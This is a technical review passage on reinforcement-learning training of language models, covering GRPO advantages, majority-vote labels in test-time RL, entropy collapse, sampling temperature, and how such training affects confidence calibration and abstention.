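Training can change whether agreement among a model's answers is a sign that they are correct. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, studied self-distillation, which trains a model to predict, without seeing a solution, what it would predict if it saw one. They call it false consensus when at least 75% of 16 samples share a wrong answer.

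On competition problems from outside the training set, models trained with a standard loss, forward KL, became less accurate as their answers agreed more. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose from just above 60% to its highest level. With the paper's own loss, which gives little weight to tokens that have low probability under the model, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% over the same range. Neither method is GRPO, but if the training method can reverse the relationship between agreement and accuracy, a developer can't assume that agreement will predict accuracy in the same way after training as before.

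### When the majority answer becomes the label

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), relies on agreement to train a model on questions without reference answers. The model generates 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. The trainer then updates the model on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 46.5% to 83.4%.

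*SelectTTRL* (2026) sets out this reward together with GRPO's advantage. If a fraction *f* of the group matches the label, the two possible advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{match}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

When *f* is 1, every reward is 1 and the group again gives no gradient, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. For any smaller *f*, responses with the leading answer have a positive advantage and all others have a negative one. In the table, the leading answer in each group of eight is also the label.

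| Group of eight | Advantages with the reference answer as label | Advantages with the majority answer as label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight right | all 0 | all 0 |
| Seven right, one wrong | right +0.38, wrong −2.65 | right +0.38, wrong −2.65 |
| Seven with the same wrong answer, one right | right +2.65, wrong −0.38 | right −2.65, wrong +0.38 |
| Eight with the same wrong answer | all 0 | all 0 |

The third row is the dangerous one because the majority label strongly discourages the one right response, which a reference answer would strongly reinforce. Each such update makes the group more likely to be unanimous next time, and once the group is unanimous, its rewards can't undo the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows from round to round. *Detecting and Mitigating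 the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the reward is reliable only while the right answer holds the majority.

An abstention alongside seven identical answers would get the same −2.65 as any other dissenting response. Unlike a correctness-only reward, a majority label could also reinforce abstaining. If most of the group answered "I don't know" and the software counted that as an answer, "I don't know" would become the label.

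Yan and colleagues were concerned that when the majority is weak, a few possibly wrong responses dominate the update. For example, if the leading answer has only two of eight votes, each response that gives it gets an advantage of 1.73. Their method, SCRL, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes rare answers whose responses had above-average token entropy, meaning the model was less certain of each next token.

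With 32 samples per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3%. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, on which ordinary majority-label training broke down. SCRL does not address consistent errors, because a unanimous wrong answer easily passes both thresholds. Under its reward formula, every response in such a group earns a reward of 1, so the advantages are still zero. When a group is nearly unanimous and wrong, training still moves the model toward the leading answer.

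*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the leading answer with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. If the check succeeds, responses with that answer earn a reward. If it fails, the method penalizes the leading answer and favors the more popular of the remaining ones. For example, if six of eight responses share an answer that Lean can't verify and the other two share a different one, the formula gives advantages of −0.58 to the six and +1.73 to the two. This reverses the push toward unanimity, but it sometimes penalizes a correct answer, because the check failed to confirm 12% of correct answers. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

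Across nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% with JURY-RL, the same as with reference answers, and 41.4% with majority labels. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded the leading answer after a failed check, the average dropped to 34.2%. They conclude that rewarding unverified agreement speeds up collapse. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if the leading answer earns the reward whether or not the check succeeds, the rewards are the same as with majority labels. The gap between 34.2% and 41.4% must then come from chance or from other details of the runs. The number of different answers per problem is more convincing evidence, since it stayed high with JURY-RL but quickly collapsed with majority labels.

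JURY-RL can't correct a unanimous error either. When all responses share an unverified answer, there is no other answer to favor, and the formula gives every response a reward of zero.

Neither study measured expressed uncertainty. Yan and colleagues evaluated accuracy, label quality and token entropy, and Chen and colleagues evaluated accuracy and the variety of answers.

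## Why do samples agree more as training goes on, and what does temperature change?

Samples agree more because updates from mixed groups mostly move probability toward answers that were already likely. Sampling at a higher temperature makes responses more varied but doesn't stop this shift on its own.

### Token entropy

Before each token of a response, the model has a probability $p_v$ for every possible next token *v*. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread:

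$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm). A 90/10 split gives 0.33 and a 99/1 split gives 0.06. Researchers average these values over positions and prompts and call the result the model's entropy. A steep fall in this average during training is called entropy collapse.

Entropy measures variation in the model's choice of tokens, not in its final answers. A model can word the same answer in many ways, or reach different answers through nearly identical derivations. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's responses to competition problems tended to use less varied phrases when entropy was lower, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They did not count distinct answers, so the link between low entropy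 and agreeing answers is plausible but less well measured.

### Why rewarding likely answers concentrates probability

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which later work builds on, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Without a countermeasure, entropy fell to near zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They had filtered out prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, so the collapse came from groups with both right and wrong responses, not from zero-advantage groups.

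For one small policy-gradient step, Cui and colleagues derive

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\bigr)$$

Here *a* is a token or a whole response, π(*a*) its probability, *A*(*a*) its advantage and η the step size. When likely choices also have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each choice's score separately, which isn't true of a network with shared parameters.

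Suppose a model gives answer X with probability 0.8 and answer Y with probability 0.2, and X is right. After standard-deviation normalization, X's advantage is 0.5 and Y's is −2. Each answer's logit (the raw score behind its probability) changes by the step size times the answer's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, far larger than in practice, X's logit rises by 0.4 and Y's falls by 0.4. X's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.33. If Y is right instead, the advantages and logit changes reverse sign, so X's probability falls to 0.64 and entropy rises to 0.65.

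So entropy falls on questions where the model's most likely answer is right and rises where it is wrong. It falls overall because likely answers are right more often than unlikely ones. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, tracked the fall in entropy, and was larger on easier prompts, where the answers that samples increasingly agree on are usually right.

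Training can correct a wrong answer that the model favors only when the group contains a right answer, so it corrects the wrong answers the model gives most often least frequently. If the model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one otherwise, 83% of groups of eight samples contain a right answer. If it gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, only 15% do.

Jin and colleagues trace the cause to tokens with positive advantages. Reinforcing a sampled token takes probability away from all the others at that position, and the sampled token is usually one that was already likely. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one group of tokens dropped at a time. Final entropy was 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 0.018, and 0.88 without the positive-advantage tokens. Both runs were less accurate than ordinary GRPO, averaging 42.3% and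 42.7% respectively on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0%.

### What speeds up the fall

The same study identifies three factors that affect how fast entropy falls. One is the clipping limit. With the usual limit of 20%, the incentive to raise a token with a probability of 0.02 stops at 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit because that would be above 1. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens that did well. Raising the upper limit to 28%, as DAPO's training recipe introduced, led to a final entropy of 0.54. Widening the lower limit to 28% instead, which lets rare penalized tokens fall further, led to 0.016. When a rare abstention earns a positive advantage, the upper limit slows the increase in its probability but doesn't prevent further increases, since the limit resets with each batch of samples.

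Entropy also depends on how many updates the trainer takes on each batch. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. When the upper limit was raised, extra updates made entropy rise faster, so they amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way.

Entropy also falls further when the training questions are less varied. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 problems from nine clusters of similar problems, entropy ended at 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000. Average accuracy was 45.1% with the small set and 44.1% with the full one, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference in entropy.

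Researchers disagree about whether a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Cui and colleagues fitted their runs with the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where *R* is accuracy, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and dataset. On this curve, accuracy rises only as entropy falls and reaches its maximum when entropy is zero, though they warn that the curve may not be universal. Jin and colleagues added a bonus for entropy that applied only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy ended at 0.31, and average accuracy was 45.4%, slightly higher than without the bonus, so the loss of entropy was avoidable for at least that model.

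A fixed entropy bonus is harder to get right. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 stabilized entropy but did not outperform other methods. Limiting changes to the few tokens with extreme covariance worked better. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had a mean covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Penalizing changes to such tokens kept entropy more than ten times higher and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 45.8% to 52.2%, but the tests did not measure confidence.

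### Entropy and calibration

Jin and colleagues compared entropy with a form of confidence, the average log probability per token of each response. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. After GRPO, the probabilities of both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed.

They then varied entropy on purpose by adding a term to the training objective that either penalized or rewarded it.

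| Run | Entropy collapse | Overconfidence and loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on entropy (weight −0.001) | most severe | most severe |
| Ordinary GRPO | severe | severe |
| Bonus for entropy (weight 0.001) | milder | milder |
| Bonus for entropy (weight 0.002) | none, entropy rises late in training | mildest |

Jin and colleagues conclude that miscalibration worsens as entropy collapses. Part of that result is nearly true by definition, because entropy is the average negative log probability of the tokens a model samples. When it falls, the probabilities of sampled responses must rise on average. Higher probabilities are not necessarily a sign of overconfidence, since accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 20% to about 45%.

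The narrower gap is the more informative finding because it suggests that the probabilities separate right from wrong responses less well. But the narrowing could be partly an artifact, since log probabilities can't exceed zero and two distributions that both move up toward zero get squeezed together. AUROC depends only on how the responses are ranked, so it would show whether the probabilities had become worse at separating right responses from wrong ones.

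There is probably some link between entropy and calibration, since the order was the same in all four runs, but this comparison covers only one model. It also concerns uncertainty that the model doesn't express in its text. An entropy bonus that lowers token probabilities might not change a stated confidence of 95%, and it gives a model no particular reason to abstain.

### From lower entropy to fewer prompts that teach

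As probability concentrates, more groups become unanimous. If training raises the chance of a right answer to some question from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of its groups of eight with zero advantage rises from 17% to 66%. Fewer questions then contribute to the gradient. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on less varied questions lowered entropy, so agreement could lead to further agreement. This last step is an inference, because they varied the dataset and not the share of mixed groups.

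The process works like a ratchet, because mixed groups tighten the distribution and unanimous ones can't loosen it again.

Collapsed models can still recover with help from other questions, so the loop isn't always permanent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) took models trained with a reward for their own certainty, which needs no grader, and continued training them with GRPO for only 40 steps. Two of the three collapsed models came within half a percentage point of the peak accuracy reached by a run started from an earlier, more varied checkpoint. The third, which had the lowest entropy, peaked at 13.9% accuracy and then declined to 12.9%.

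### Overtraining before reinforcement learning

The concentration can begin before reinforcement learning. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, and often choose the most accurate resulting version as the starting point for GRPO. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tested this practice on versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B fine-tuned for 1.0 to 5.8 passes over 5,000 coding problems. In the table, "success in one attempt" is the rate before GRPO, and "peak success in ten" is the highest rate during GRPO of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts.

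| Passes through the examples | Entropy before GRPO | Success in one attempt | Peak success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version that looked best before GRPO did worst after it. GRPO also widened the entropy gap between versions. By the lowest reading over five test prompts, the least-trained version had 4.3 times the entropy of the most-trained one at step 10 and 12.3 times at step 400. Neither a penalty for moving away from the reference model nor a smoother training target fixed the overtrained version.

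The paper explains this as a cycle in which low entropy makes the samples nearly identical, identical samples get equal rewards, and the gradient vanishes. One step in that explanation is weak, because near-identical samples don't by themselves lower a model's average success. The most-trained version's single-attempt success rate nevertheless fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. The paper attributes further losses to leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay, but it did not test these separately. The same model's success rate in ten attempts later recovered from 17.6% to 33.1%, so its gradient had not vanished entirely.

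Entropy alone also doesn't predict the outcome. The version with 3.8 passes had slightly more entropy than the one with 1.9 but did much worse. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained the same way, had an entropy of 0.185 after 5.8 passes and still improved under GRPO. It solved 41% of problems in one attempt at the start, so its groups were seldom all wrong. Low entropy seems most dangerous when success is also rare. The gap between the Qwen versions was much smaller in a final evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, where the least-trained scored 59.7% and the most-trained 55.3%.

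Gentler fine-tuning may help. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far each fine-tuning update moves the model. Models fine-tuned this way kept higher entropy throughout later reinforcement learning and ended up more accurate than models given standard fine-tuning. Like the coding study, it measured only task success. An overtrained model might also have stopped hedging, particularly if the example solutions contained no hedges, but neither study tested this.

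### What temperature does to a rare abstention

Sampling temperature *T* changes the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. An option with probability $p_i$ at temperature 1 gets

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Below 1, likely options gain at the expense of unlikely ones. Above 1, the reverse happens.

Suppose the model makes a single choice, abstaining with 2% probability and giving one particular answer with 98% probability. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds of abstaining are $(0.02/0.98)^{1/0.6}$, or about 0.0015.

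| Temperature | Chance of abstaining | Chance of at least one abstention in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.77% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 3.8% | 26% |

This simplified account assumes that a single choice between two options determines the response. In real text, temperature affects every token, "I don't know" takes several tokens, and a model may decide to abstain only after reasoning at length.

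The effect of temperature also depends on how many answers share the other 98%. If seven answers share it equally, the chance of abstaining at temperature 0.6 is 0.55%, compared with 0.15% when one answer has all of it. If 49 answers have 2% each, temperature makes no difference, because all fifty options are equally likely. So a low temperature reduces sampled abstentions most when one answer dominates, which is also when the samples agree.

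Since GRPO reinforces only what it samples, a low training temperature can keep a model from learning to abstain even under a three-outcome reward.

If the reward depends only on correctness, a higher temperature could do harm, because the model samples more abstentions and training then makes them less likely. For a higher temperature to help a model learn to abstain, the reward must give credit for abstaining.

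Raising the temperature also restores little of what training has removed. If training has cut the chance of abstaining from 2% to 0.01%, a temperature of 1.2 raises it to only about 0.05%, and fewer than one group in 250 would contain an abstention.

### Why a higher temperature does not stop the collapse

In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling temperature of ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy fell steadily at every setting. To find out why, they added 64 extra responses, sampled at a high or low temperature, to each batch of 4,096, and used only the rewarded or only the penalized ones.

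| Extra responses | Rewarded ones only | Penalized ones only |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | entropy rises, reward stays competitive | entropy falls faster than in ordinary GRPO |
| Low temperature | entropy falls faster | entropy rises, but reward quickly collapses |

Responses sampled at a high temperature contain more unlikely tokens. Rewarding these responses makes such tokens more likely and flattens the distribution, while penalizing them makes the tokens even less likely. An ordinary group contains both rewarded and penalized responses, so a higher temperature strengthens both of these opposing effects and the net change is small.

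Wang and colleagues prove that if updates on rewarded samples are reducing entropy, raising the temperature slightly above 1 slows the reduction. The proof concerns a simplified model with independent choices, and the evidence for penalized samples is experimental.

Under a correctness-only reward, an abstention falls in the worst cell of the table. A high temperature makes this unlikely response more common, and training then penalizes it.

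Wang and colleagues used this finding to control entropy. When entropy is below a chosen target, the trainer adds a few rewarded responses sampled at temperatures up to 1.2. When entropy is above the target, it adds rewarded responses sampled at temperatures of 0.8 or higher. This held entropy near the target and raised the model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.8%. The benchmark results cover only accuracy. If the reward depends only on correctness, the extra responses are all correct answers, so the method preserves variety among correct answers but does not directly preserve abstentions.

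A second obstacle arises when the trainer corrects for the changed temperature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, added a small term to GRPO that reinforces correct responses. They varied the sampling temperature separately from the distribution that the gradient represents, which can be changed with importance weights. These weights count each token more or less depending on how likely it would have been under another distribution.

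| Samples drawn at | Weighted to represent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary temperature | ordinary temperature | collapses |
| high temperature | high temperature | stays under control |
| ordinary temperature | high temperature | stays under control |
| high temperature | ordinary temperature | collapses |

The average gradient depends on the distribution it is averaged over, not on whether unusual samples appear. In the two-option example, a temperature of 1.2 makes the abstention almost twice as frequent (3.8% instead of 2%), but weighting back to temperature 1 multiplies each abstention's contribution by about 0.53, so the average contribution stays the same. The individual contributions are smaller but more frequent, which could still be useful for a behavior that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Li and colleagues tested entropy and accuracy, not rare behaviors of this kind.

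### When the sampler lags behind the model

Large training systems often generate responses with an older copy of the model, called the sampler, because waiting for the newest copy wastes time. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, found that a *lower* temperature makes this safer. In these experiments, the sampler received new weights only periodically, and importance weights, capped at 2, corrected for the difference between the sampler and the model in training.

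With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school math problems and a refresh every 192 updates, all three runs at temperature 1 reached about 81% accuracy, then broke down shortly before the refresh and ended between 47% and 61%. Three matching runs at temperature 0.8 stayed stable and ended at 85% to 86%. With a refresh every 96 updates, runs at both temperatures were stable and about equally accurate.

Sampling at a higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens. The probabilities that the model in training assigns to these tokens drift fastest from the ones the sampler used, until capped weights can't correct the mismatch. After 110 updates, the divergence between the model and the sampler was about 0.12 nats per token at temperature 1 and 0.05 to 0.06 at 0.8.

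Pan used the first results on a 7-billion-parameter model to predict that, with a refresh every 144 updates, training would break down at temperature 1 but not at 0.8. Both runs at temperature 1 did break down before their first refresh, and both runs at 0.8 reached it without breaking down. Temperatures below 0.8 gave no further protection, and with a refresh every 288 updates, runs at every temperature tested eventually broke down.

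This appears to contradict earlier experiments by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which Pan cites, where training at a temperature of 0.6 became unstable early and training at 1.2 was slower but safer. The results differ because their sampler was up to date, in which case lowering the temperature only reduces the variety of samples. When the sampler lags behind the trainer, raising the temperature adds samples that the trainer can no longer correct for, which can do more harm than losing variety, so no single temperature is best for both cases.

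Pan also tried adjusting the temperature to reduce the number of unanimous groups. When the share of groups with mixed rewards fell below 55%, a controller moved the temperature in whichever direction produced more of them. With frequent refreshes, final accuracy was within one percentage point of that at a constant temperature of 0.8. With a refresh every 192 updates, the controller raised the temperature to 1.05 and accuracy collapsed to 19%. This was only one run, but it suggests that raising the temperature to reduce agreement can hurt accuracy.

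These results are about accuracy, and a temperature that is good for stability may be bad for rare abstentions. In the two-option example, lowering the temperature to 0.8 cuts the chance of seeing an abstention in eight samples from 15% to 6%. Correcting for this would take an importance weight of 2.6 on each abstention, but the weight is capped at 2, so abstentions lose about a quarter of their average effect on the update, even before any change in the group's baseline.

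### Groups with two temperatures

A trainer can also mix temperatures within a group. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples part of each group at a low temperature and the rest at a high one. The mean and standard deviation are computed from the rewards of all the responses, but only the high-temperature responses contribute to the gradient. The low-temperature ones serve as a reference for what the model does by default.

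Computing the baseline from both the low- and high-temperature responses, instead of the high-temperature ones alone, raises the high-temperature responses' advantages when they earn more on average than the low-temperature ones and lowers them when they earn less. Suppose all four low-temperature responses are wrong and one of four high-temperature responses is right. The right one gets an advantage of +2.65, and the three wrong high-temperature ones get −0.38 each. If instead all four low-temperature responses are right and only two of the high-temperature ones are, the two right high-temperature responses get +0.58 each and the two wrong ones get −1.73 each, so the high-temperature responses have a negative total advantage. Based on the pattern in *SCOPE-RL*, this should lower entropy.

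The method also gives more weight to tokens at positions where the change in temperature alters the next-token probabilities most. Qwen3-14B averaged 69.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 67.0% with GRPO. Lin and colleagues also report gains in coding and agent tasks, all measured by success.

Mixing temperatures within a group could help train abstention if the reward ranked abstaining above a wrong answer. For example, a group might contain four low-temperature responses that share an error and four high-temperature responses, of which three repeat the error and one abstains. If wrong answers score -1 and abstentions score 0, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. A group sampled only at the low temperature would probably have been unanimous and provided no learning signal. Under a correctness-only reward, all eight responses earn 0, so mixing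 the temperatures changes nothing.

### Temperature when people use the model

Changing the temperature after training doesn't change the model's parameters, only which of its possible responses a user gets. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in the two-option example a user would never see the abstention. Low temperatures also exaggerate agreement. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time at temperature 1, eight samples will all match 6% of the time. At temperature 0.6, they will all match 17% of the time, so a user who takes agreement as a sign of confidence has to account for the temperature.

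Raising the temperature may no longer add much variety to a model's answers after reinforcement learning. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, sampled several models at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6 and measured how often at least one of up to 16 attempts was right. Higher temperatures helped the ordinary Qwen3-4B model but slightly hurt its reasoning version. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in other training, and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, still did better at higher temperatures. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the most likely token typically had more than 90% of the probability, and the top two together had more than 99%.

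When Tan and colleagues converted the activations of the model's intermediate layers into token probabilities, entropy stayed high until the last few layers and then dropped sharply. Drawing on the intermediate layers during sampling raised average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for one attempt and 1.0 for sixteen. These gains suggest that the intermediate layers retain some useful variety. But their entropy could warn of wrong answers only if it were higher on the questions the model gets wrong, and the gains don't show that.

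## Does reinforcement learning on correctness make models overconfident?

Reinforcement learning on correctness usually makes models more confident, but on the kind of problem they train on, accuracy tends to rise faster, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. The harm is clearer on unfamiliar tasks and in abstention, because models trained only on correctness can almost entirely stop declining to answer.

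### Calibration error before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training makes models overconfident. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

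Their full results are more mixed, and two other papers give comparable figures. In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, then tested it on mathematics and on other tasks such as trivia and reading comprehension. In *C²GSPG*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on logic puzzles, where the reward also covered format. In the table, "token probability" is confidence computed from the probabilities of a response's tokens, and each arrow points from the value before training to the value after.

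| Source | Test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | five mathematics benchmarks | token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | five mathematics benchmarks | stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Wang and colleagues | eight mathematics benchmarks | stated | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
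| Wang and colleagues | eight other benchmarks | stated | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |
| Liu and colleagues | six mathematics benchmarks | token probability | 34.3% → 42.8% | 0.575 → 0.501 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | logic puzzles | token probability | 5.8% → 38.1% | 0.705 → 0.497 | – |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in five of the six comparisons. It also fell in nine of the ten comparisons for the other models Ma and colleagues trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

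ECE can fall without the model expressing more doubt. If a model states 95% for every answer and its accuracy improves from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35, although its replies sound as certain as before. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of mean confidence, and in general an upper limit on it. For Wang and colleagues' model, the estimate rises from 0.94 to 0.96 on mathematics and from 0.92 to 0.95 on the other tasks, so stated confidence probably rose a little on both. On mathematics, ECE still fell because accuracy rose by more. On the other tasks, ECE rose, and a drop in accuracy accounts for about a third of that rise.

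The same arithmetic raises a question about Ma and colleagues' headline figures. They say they evaluated on the AIME 2024 competition, but their table for that benchmark implies a mean confidence after training of at most 0.80 by token probability and 0.92 by stated confidence, so the figure of 0.98 must come from some other measurement. The two PCE values match the five-benchmark averages for token probability, not the AIME 2024 results. They also can't come from the printed formula, which makes PCE a part of ECE and therefore never larger than it. The table lists a PCE of 0.362 beside an ECE of 0.248. Perhaps the researchers divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew on the overconfident answers while the overall gap shrank. For stated confidence, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

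Most of the overconfidence existed before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per training question from three models that had not been trained on the task. Many of the responses were wrong, but fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Correctness-only training changed ECE by 0.03 to 0.05, which is small compared with the starting values of 0.34 to 0.47.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

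Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict is built into the objective. Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to a response. They assume that the model is overconfident, so the mean of φ exceeds the mean of *R*, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence. A training step that improves accuracy moves probability toward right responses. Since these carry higher confidence, mean confidence rises too, when an overconfident model needs it to fall. In symbols, the inner product of the two gradients is

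$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \varphi) < 0$$

Here $J_{\text{acc}}$ is expected accuracy, $J_{\text{cal}}$ is the negative of a calibration loss ℓ, and *c* is mean confidence. The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output distribution. A negative value means that a step toward one goal moves the model away from the other.

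The proof lets the loss change only through confidence, but the loss compares confidence with accuracy, and the same training step also raises accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and its confidence is 0.9 for right responses and 0.8 for wrong ones. Mean confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If training raises accuracy to 60%, mean confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. In general, when accuracy rises in proportion to Var(*R*), confidence rises in proportion to Cov(*R*, φ), which can't exceed the variance as long as φ lies between 0 and 1. Shifting probability toward right responses therefore narrows the average gap, as in most rows of the table.

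A different kind of conflict is still possible. The argument relies on φ being a fixed property of each response, but if the confidence is the response's own probability, reinforcing the response raises φ directly. Ma and colleagues also claim that any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response, which would force token-probability confidence to its maximum. Their appendix supports a weaker claim, because every distribution over correct responses earns the same correctness-only reward. The sharpening must then come from how training proceeds, such as the fall in entropy on questions where the most likely answer is already correct.

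Experimental results on the supposed trade-off also conflict. RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty on stated confidence from the correctness reward. In Ma and colleagues' runs, it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, though the average over five benchmarks fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%. In Wang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher with the penalty (65.3%) than without it (64.2%).

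For 0/1 rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy update and their calibration term always push a response's probability in the same direction, up if the response is right and down if it is wrong. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' theorem, but the two theorems concern different targets. Ma and colleagues compare average confidence on a question with average accuracy, while Liu and colleagues compare each response's probability with its own outcome. Their calibration term depends on *r* − *c*, the reward minus the response's confidence, where GRPO uses the reward minus the group mean. If eight responses share a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9, GRPO's difference is 0 and theirs is −0.9, so their term would still lower the shared answer's probability.

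### Do wrong answers come to look as certain as right ones?

Average confidence matters less to a user than whether confidence is lower on the wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found that the gap in token probability between right and wrong responses narrowed under GRPO, which left open whether confidence became worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 DeepScaleR problems. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model gave its own tokens high probability. For each question, they calculated the chance that a right response had lower perplexity than a wrong one, then averaged over questions.

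This score fell steadily during GRPO training while accuracy rose. It also fell under GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses. After GRPO, the score on AIME 2025 was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger one, so perplexity had become almost useless for choosing between two of the larger model's answers to one question. A score below 0.5 would mean that wrong responses usually looked more certain than right ones. The paper describes the result that way, but it was true only on some questions, not on average.

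To explain the decline, the paper rewrites the GRPO update in terms of pairs. Without standard-deviation normalization, and ignoring clipping, the update increases

$$E\bigl[(R_1 - R_2)(s_1 - s_2)\bigr]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average log probabilities per token of two responses to the same question. Pairs with equal rewards drop out. In the other pairs, the update widens the lead of the right response over the wrong one, which sounds like exactly what good ranking requires. But the objective is linear, so a large lead counts for more than a correct order. Suppose the right response leads by 0.2 on one question and trails by 0.1 on another. Changing these to a lead of 1.0 and a deficit of 0.3 improves the total from 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the second pair in the wrong order.

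The theorem shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee better ranking, although the paper's abstract suggests that the ranking must get worse. The paper explains the actual decline less formally, by arguing that GRPO overfits easy problems and sharpens the whole distribution, which lowers perplexity for both right and wrong responses.

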